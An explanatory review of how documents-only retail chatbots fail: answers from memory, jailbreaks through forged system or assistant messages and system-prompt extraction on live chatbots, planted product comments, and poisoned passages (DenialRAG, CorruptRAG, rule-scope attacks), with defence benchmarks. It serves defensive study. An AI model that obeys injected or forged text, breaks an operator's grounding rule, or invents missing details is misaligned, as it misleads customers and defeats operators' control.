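| Model | Prompt with the order to abstain | Same prompt without it | Order to abstain and to quote evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 27% | 31% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0% | 13% | 4% |
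| Mistral 7B, base | 32% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 16% | 21% | 15% |

These rates are minimums, and the true rates could be much higher because no model gets every answerable question right. A 0% in the table means only that the calculation can't rule out zero. The tuned models ran without their usual chat formatting, which made their answers wordy and less accurate.

Removing the instruction to abstain raised the minimum by at least five points for both tuned models but hardly changed it for the base version of Mistral. This is consistent with the instruction working only on models that have learned to follow instructions. It also suggests that An and colleagues would have seen fewer answers from memory if their prompt had told models when to decline.

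Asking for a supporting quotation from the documents made little difference to three of the four models in the table. The base version of Llama 3 8B, which isn't in the table, rose from a minimum of 9% to 37% under that prompt. The prompt also included a worked example, which may have helped the model produce the sort of answer the team wanted but plainly didn't lead it to abstain.

Cuconasu and colleagues describe a trade-off between a model's trustworthiness and its accuracy. The base models scored higher on most of the tests, partly because they broke the documents-only rule and answered from memory. Those answers would have counted in their favor on a leaderboard that scored only correctness, and an operator who relied on it could end up choosing the model least suited to a documents-only assistant.

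FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that Jacovi and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models can base their responses on a long document. An and colleagues cite it as evidence that models still found it hard to stay accurate to a given text. Its scores can help a shop choose a model, but they don't measure how often models answer from memory. When the document doesn't support a sentence, the model may have drawn on memory, misread the document, or made something up.

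### When the customer is attacking

An attacker's success rate matters only if operators have set a rule to break, and most seem to have done so. Kaya and colleagues recovered the system prompts of 219 of the 300 chatbots they tried, all on sites that used the same popular plugin. Of those prompts, 97% included an instruction to reject questions outside the chatbot's intended scope. One typical line is close to the shop's documents-only instruction: if the answer "is not included in the info", the chatbot should reply that it isn't sure.

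Few of the operators had thought hard about the wording, since about 76% of the recovered prompts were minor variations on default templates. The most common pattern, found in 36% of cases, was an instruction to act as a sales agent and respond positively. The team classed it as insecure because it set no strict limits. The 81 chatbots that didn't reveal their prompts may have had stricter ones, so the sample could make operators look more careless than they are.

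Kaya and colleagues then built a simulated sales assistant for a company that makes water bottles, and tried to get it to write a short computer program. They tested the loose sales prompt, a hardened version that forbade tasks unrelated to the assistant's role, and a still stricter version that also banned coding by name. They placed the attacker's text in an ordinary customer message, a forged assistant reply, or a forged system message, and ran each combination ten times on each model.

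| Provider | Where the attacker's text appeared | Loose prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt that bans coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (five models) | Customer's message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Forged assistant reply | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Forged system message | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic (three models) | Customer's message | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Forged assistant reply | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
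| Google (three models) | Customer's message | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Forged assistant reply | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

The numbers are average successes out of ten. There are no forged system messages for Anthropic or Google because their models accept only one system message.

Ordinary customers' messages succeeded in only 11 of 330 runs across all eleven models and three prompts. All 11 were on Google models under the loose prompt, and ten were on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper's text gives a success rate of about 20% for customers' messages under the loose prompt, but its own results average 10%.

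Models from the same company failed at different rates, which the averages don't show. All of Anthropic's failures came from Haiku 3.5, the smallest of its three models, while both versions of Sonnet refused every time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote the program in all ten runs after a forged system message, even when the operator's prompt explicitly banned coding. The full-size GPT-4.1 never did so under that prompt.

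The attack succeeded in 0 of 150 runs on the OpenAI models. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably be below 2%. But each run repeated much the same attack, which the team had picked from five candidates after trying them on some of the models, and they say they weren't trying to develop new or advanced attacks. The result shows that these models reliably resist a simple attempt, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a customer who keeps changing her message. The people Guo and colleagues paid to keep revising their attacks still sometimes broke a model trained on the instruction hierarchy.

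Success also depended on the attacker's goal. In another test, the attacker tried to make the assistant send an internal notification to the wrong channel with a link the attacker had chosen. This attack worked through customer messages in every run on all three Google models and on Haiku 3.5, under all three system prompts. Yet under the hardened prompts, those same models had refused every customer request for code.

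### From off-task work to memory answers

Kaya and colleagues' figures are at best a proxy for the rate of memory answers, because they come from requests to write code, which is off-task work. A success was a memory answer in the sense that the program had to come from the model's training, since nothing on a site about water bottles explains how to write it. But the customer with the shoes is asking about returns, which the shop's assistant is there to handle. A model that refuses to write code because the request looks out of place might still answer her from memory and say "14 days".

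The most effective prompt in the experiment also has no obvious counterpart for grounding. Banning coding by name lowered OpenAI's average after forged system messages from 6.2 to 2.4. A shop can name coding, poetry and homework as forbidden tasks, but it can't ban questions about return periods, because it wants the assistant to answer them without using memory as a source.

A test with a planted review comes somewhat closer to the shop's problem. An honest customer asked about a bottle, and a malicious comment on the product page was written to make the assistant search the web for a rival brand and show her the results. If the attack worked, part of the answer came from outside the operator's documents, though from a search engine and not from memory.

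When the simulated site put retrieved text under the low-authority tool role, the comment succeeded in 6% to 13% of runs on average, depending on the system prompt. When the site added the text to the end of the system prompt, as several real plugins do, the comment succeeded in 32% to 41%. Hardening the system prompt had only a moderate effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most vulnerable overall, and the comment never worked on Haiku 3.5. But Haiku had been vulnerable to customers' messages in the notification test, so an operator can't assume that a model which resists planted text will also resist its customers.

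An and colleagues found that retrieval itself gives some protection. They took harmful questions that two models had refused and used a search program to find strings of text that would make the models answer. Strings that worked without passages mostly failed once the prompt contained passages. Strings built with passages in the prompt did better, but adding a string to the question changed which passages the retriever returned, and the success rate dropped again. A message that worked on an ordinary chatbot may therefore be less likely to work on a grounded assistant. These attacks were designed to elicit forbidden content, and the team didn't record whether the answers came from memory or from the passages.

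All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may well resist better, but the plugins matter as much as the models. When Kaya and colleagues asked 300 live chatbots for their system prompts, 1% complied with an ordinary message and more than half complied with a forged one. The eight plugins that allowed such forgeries ran on about 8,000 websites. After the team reported the problem in October 2024, the developer of the most popular plugin fixed it within about two months. Another developer said that some of its customers' workflows depended on editing messages, and only added a warning to its logs.

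### Public cases

The popular plugin's new default prompts also explicitly prohibit coding. Kaya and colleagues think this was probably a response to abuse that the plugin's users had reported. A handful of better-known companies have publicly had the same problem.

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, got its chatbot to write computer code, which is the kind of off-task work Kaya and colleagues measured. One of them also got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. That was a different failure, because the price came from the customer and not from the model's training.

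Later stories have involved Gap, whose chatbot comes from Sierra, and, in 2026, Amazon's shopping assistant. The case involving the restaurant chain Chipotle is disputed. Chipotle said a widely shared post about its chatbot was fabricated, but Gizmodo later reported otherwise. Screenshots are easy to fake, and a company has an interest in claiming that one was faked, so an outsider needs the original conversation log to settle the matter.

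We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many people tried the same thing and got a refusal, which they had no reason to post. The cases that spread are also the funny ones, such as a car for a dollar or a shop assistant that writes software. A customer who reads "14 days" instead of 30 will probably never find out that the answer was wrong, because it looks ordinary. The Air Canada chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares looked ordinary too, and it became public only because the passenger relied on the answer and then pursued the airline for the money.

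## What strict grounding costs when documents are false or lack the answer

Suppose the shop's assistant always follows the documents-only instruction, so nobody can make it answer "14 days" from memory. If someone then plants the fake returns page, the assistant tells the customer with the shoes that she has 90 days, because it can't use what it learned in training to question the page. People who want to keep memory as a check conclude that stricter grounding makes bypass harder but leaves the operator more exposed to false documents. If they are right, every improvement in grounding makes poisoning more effective.

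### A model that obeys completely

Iliano Fasolino measured both sides of this trade-off in *In RAG We Trust?*, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to run on a small computer. The model received three passages with each question, and it abstained in all 147 runs where the passages were irrelevant. In other runs, a program altered some of the passages after the search by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". An altered passage might, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The experiment produced 1,911 replies, including the controls.

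The model answered 77.6% of the questions correctly with clean passages and 83.7% with no passages. Altering the passages had a large effect.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Replies repeating a false detail | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| One | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Two | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Three | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The losses are a share of the answers that had been correct with clean passages. The last two columns cover all replies. They overlap because more than half of the replies that repeated a false detail also gave no definite answer.

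Fasolino concludes that context replaces memory rather than competing with it. The model could answer most of the questions from memory, but never did so when the passages were irrelevant. If this interpretation is right, the instruction has already excluded what the model learned, so a false passage doesn't have to overcome it.

The abstentions complicate that account. If nothing kept the model from accepting false passages, it should usually have repeated a swapped name when all three passages contained them. It did so in only 14% of replies and abstained far more often. The swaps may have left some passages too garbled to use (an earlier run had produced the location "Madrid, Germany"), or the model's memory may still have had some influence. Either way, much of the damage was lost answers, which mislead a customer less than false ones.

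The experiment also used only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places. The 72.0% comes from only 105 runs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. The mix of questions differs between rows because the program could alter a passage only if it found something to change. That would explain why the model abstained in 31.3% of runs in the first row but only 12.2% of the separate runs with clean passages. The test without passages needed a different instruction, which makes the six-point advantage for memory uncertain. Fasolino also withdrew four claims from an earlier version, whose supposedly clean baseline had included one altered passage in every run.

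Retrieval looks far more valuable when the model knows less. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested the same model on multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. It scored 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with clean ones and 27% with documents that contained factual errors. The clean documents were written from the exam questions and stated the answers, so the score with a real collection would be lower than 98.6%. Still, falling back on memory would have raised the score from 27% to only 42.3% when the documents were wrong, and would have lowered it by more than 50 points when they were right.

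Larger models can be just as vulnerable. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that when all the passages were false, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer from memory in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 did so in 56.3%. *IRB* (2026) reports the opposite, that models with the right information favoured it over incorrect search results. A shop that wants answers only from its documents might not welcome that, since the same tendency leads a model to answer "14 days" for the shoes.

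### One planted passage

An attacker can write a more convincing falsehood than a program can produce by swapping words. PoisonedRAG plants passages that assert a false answer, and Yang and colleagues cite a success rate above 90% for it. When Zhurekbay and colleagues limited the attack to one passage, it succeeded in 25% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

Zhurekbay and colleagues' attack, DenialRAG, also plants a single passage of at most 100 words. The passage names the true answer, calls it a misunderstanding and gives a reason to prefer the false one. Earlier attacks had mostly avoided naming the true answer because doing so might make the model more likely to recall it. The researchers tested DenialRAG on three sets of 100 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The false answer appeared in 86% to 94% of replies from Mistral 7B, 41%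 to 61% from GPT-4o, and 31% to 44% from GPT-5.5. Removing the denial from the passage lowered the average success rate by 17.1 points.

GPT-5.5 was much more vulnerable to CorruptRAG, which succeeded in 69% to 91% of cases by presenting the true answer as out of date. A model's memory can contradict a false birthplace, but it can't show whether a fact has changed since training. Return periods do change, so a planted notice of a new policy would be hard for any model to reject from memory.

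The team also tried DenialRAG against defences that use memory to different degrees. InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of what it reads, and TrustRAG removes passages that appear to conflict with the model's memory or with other passages. As described earlier, Astute RAG compares passages with memory, and RobustRAG questions the model about each passage separately. These are the success rates on Natural Questions.

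| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 86% | 53% | 77% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 50% | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 46% | 48% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 18% | 41% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 19% | 36% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 28% | 26% | 62% | 8% |

Comparing passages with memory protected GPT-5.2 very well but did not protect DeepSeek. RobustRAG relies little on memory and held every model to 18% or less. This suggests that an operator can reduce exposure to a planted passage without letting the model answer from memory when its documents disagree. However, RobustRAG needs several passages that state the truth, and the shop has only one returns page.

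These rates measure only whether the false answer appears in the reply. They would count a reply that quoted the false answer to reject it as a successful attack, and a needless refusal as a successful defence.

### True facts under the wrong rule

Comparing documents with memory relies on bad documents containing something false. In *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) built attacks from true statements. In one example, the model is asked which licence covers most Android software. The right answer is Apache 2.0. The planted documents correctly explain that Android depends on one component, the Linux kernel, whose patches use a different licence, GPLv2. The model then answers "GPLv2".

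At the shop, one planted page might truthfully state that goods from outside sellers must be returned within 14 days, and another that many of the shoes on the site come from outside sellers. The customer bought her shoes from the shop itself, but the assistant tells her she has 14 days to return them. A fact-checker would find no error in either page, and a groundedness check might pass the answer because the retrieved text contains a 14-day rule for returns. The 14-day figure would also match the model's memory.

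Fan and colleagues call this rule-scope misapplication. If r is a rule, F the facts and T the question, then

r(F) = t

means only that the rule yields the answer t. It doesn't establish that r applies to T.

Three models gave the attacker's answer in 47.1% of 4,000 attempts, including those in which the team's software failed to build an attack. A stricter count, which required independent checks to confirm that the documents were valid, gave 36.1%. TrustRAG, which relies partly on memory, lowered the 47.1% rate only to 35.9%.

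On 240 sets of documents that the software did complete, the rate was 70.8%. Checking the facts lowered it only to 65.1%, while an applicability audit lowered it to 16.4%. In the audit, the model first lists each rule in the passages, its limits and whether it covers the question. A second call then answers using only the rules that passed. The audit slightly lowered accuracy on questions to which the rules did apply, from 85.1% to 82.1%. When attackers adapted to the audit, their success rate in a separate test rose from 12.1% to 24.1%.

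The audit is useful to a business whose assistant answers only from documents, because it requires no facts from memory. It checks whether a rule in a document applies to the customer, which can be determined from the document itself. It is less effective against outright false statements. PoisonedRAG attacks still succeeded 28.9% of the time under the audit, compared with 22.5% under RobustRAG.

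### Errors in both directions

If models differed only in how much they trust documents over memory, a model that relied too much on one would not also rely too much on the other. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this by keeping the facts the same and changing which source models should use. One task required them to answer from the passage alone, and another required them to ignore the passage and answer from memory.

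When a passage contradicted GPT-5.2's memory, each source interfered with answers that were supposed to come only from the other. When told to use only the passage, the model scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its memory than with one that agreed. When told to use only memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

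Some changes did help one task at the expense of the other. Adding an explanation to the contradicting passage raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when it had to answer only from the passage, but lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% when it had to answer only from memory. DenialRAG's embedded reason probably works in a similar way. When Sun and colleagues used a more strongly worded instruction, telling Mistral 7B that it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use the passage, its accuracy on plausible contradictions fell slightly, from 57.5% to 53.9%.

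A model that makes both errors could reduce both by getting better at using whichever source the instruction specifies, but that wouldn't help it judge whether the source is true.

### Answers the customer never gets

Strict grounding can also make a model fail when every document is accurate but none contains the answer. Fasolino found eight questions that the model answered correctly without passages but failed with clean ones, because the search had missed the relevant text. One of them was the question about Kaepernick's team.

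But the answers lost to abstention wouldn't all have been correct. Without passages, the model never abstained, and it answered 16.3% of the questions wrongly. Those questions were also about famous facts, whereas on clearance goods the model could only have guessed from what it had learned about other shops. The shop loses little if the assistant withholds that guess.

An ideal assistant would abstain only when it had to, but models are poor at this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which lacked essential details, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. The larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than the smallest. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These two models often made up the missing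 details, and sometimes gave a definite answer even when their reasoning was uncertain.

In most of the errors, the model answered when it should have abstained. When models did abstain, they were generally right to, and a system prompt that described when to decline produced more abstentions without many more needless ones. This is mildly encouraging for anyone running a documents-only assistant, because it suggests that telling the assistant to abstain needn't make it refuse everything. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply with caveats or a partial answer as an abstention, so "I'm not certain, but usually 14 days" might have counted as one.

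*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could recognise internally that a problem had no solution but still failed to abstain. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that in 76.2% of the cases where a model gave the attacker's answer, the same model correctly judged the rule inapplicable when asked separately. The judgement also had to control the answer, because with the audit running, attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time when the final reply was not restricted to approved rules and 16.4% when it was.

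Retrieval also changes how models decline to answer. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), models denied the premise of 32.4% of unanswerable questions when they had no documents, but of only 13.8% after a single search. They mostly answered "I don't know" instead. When the customer asks whether Sundays count towards her 14 days, telling her that the period isn't 14 days is more useful than "I don't know", provided the returns page supports the correction.

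In the tests in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), systems differed more in when they abstained than in how accurate they were when they answered. An operator who compares products by accuracy alone could easily overlook the differences in abstention.

### How far the exchange is forced

If the model answered a question about the shop's own rules from memory, it would only replace the fake page's 90 days with 14, which is also wrong. The choice between documents and memory therefore matters mainly for public facts, such as the temperature for washing wool.

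For those facts, let a be the chance that the assistant follows a passage that contradicts its memory. Suppose there are T conflicts in which the passage is true and F in which it is false, and that memory is right whenever the passage is wrong. An assistant that always answers will give

wrong answers = T(1 − a) + F × a

With 95 true passages and five false ones, following every passage (a = 1) gives five wrong answers. Following 80% of them gives 19 wrong answers from ignoring true passages and four from following false ones, or 23 in total, so strict grounding is clearly better for such a collection. If true and false passages are equally common, changing a makes no difference. The web searches used to test Astute RAG were close to that point. When only memory or only the retrieved passages were right, memory was right 47.4% of the time. Training a model to fall back on memory when documents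 look unreliable, as in Knowledgeable-R1 or *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), therefore makes more sense for web search than for a shop.

In this formula, reducing one error increases the other because a is the same for true and false passages. Any evidence that distinguishes true passages from false ones can reduce one error without increasing the other. Besides memory, this evidence can come from a record of who wrote each page, agreement among passages and the applicability audit.

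A comparison of two models also shows that one model can rely less on memory than another and still resist false documents better. In An and colleagues' test with random passages, GPT-4o answered correctly from memory 2.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Mistral 7B. Yet DenialRAG was much less successful against GPT-4o, with success rates of 41% to 61%, compared with 86% to 94% against Mistral 7B. The tests used different prompts and GPT-4o is a far more capable model, so this doesn't show that better grounding caused the resistance.

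No rule for reading documents can reveal that a plausible page is false if nothing else in the collection contradicts it. If the fake returns page were the only one in the collection and its author's name looked genuine, the assistant could still only repeat the page or withhold it.

### Flagging a page without answering from memory

An operator can withhold a suspicious page, such as the care page with the 90°C figure, and send it to staff without letting the assistant answer from memory. Any warning about the page must stay out of the reply or at least use fixed wording. A reply that added the usual washing temperature would be partly an answer from memory, and an attacker who could trigger such warnings could use them to bypass grounding.

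This is probably best done in a separate check, because models did much better when Fan and colleagues asked them directly about a rule. But memory can bias a checker too. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers against a supplied reference and compared its marks with people's on 50 examples. GPT-4o agreed with the people less than they agreed with each other, partly because it marked some answers wrong for being false in the real world, even though they matched the reference. An attacker could also plant contradictions to trigger warnings and so block good answers, much as blocker documents do.

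*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) comes closest to measuring both abilities in one system. It tested three small models on the same questions, using passages that supported the right answer, lacked any answer or supported a wrong one. With an explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. An assistant can therefore pass a test for abstention and still repeat a false claim from a planted page. Answering didn't necessarily violate the instruction, since a passage did support the wrong answer.

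Ye and colleagues tested conflict detection and answer correctness in the same system, pairing each question with a correct, irrelevant or conflicting passage, but they didn't measure abstention. Fasolino measured abstention and the effect of false passages, but tested one model with a single documents-only instruction, so the results can't show whether a looser instruction would have reduced the damage. None of these experiments included an attacker trying to make the model answer from memory. To test the trade-off directly, researchers would need to expose strict and loose versions of the same assistant to both planted falsehoods and attempts to override the grounding instruction, then count answers from memory, repeated falsehoods and correct warnings separately.
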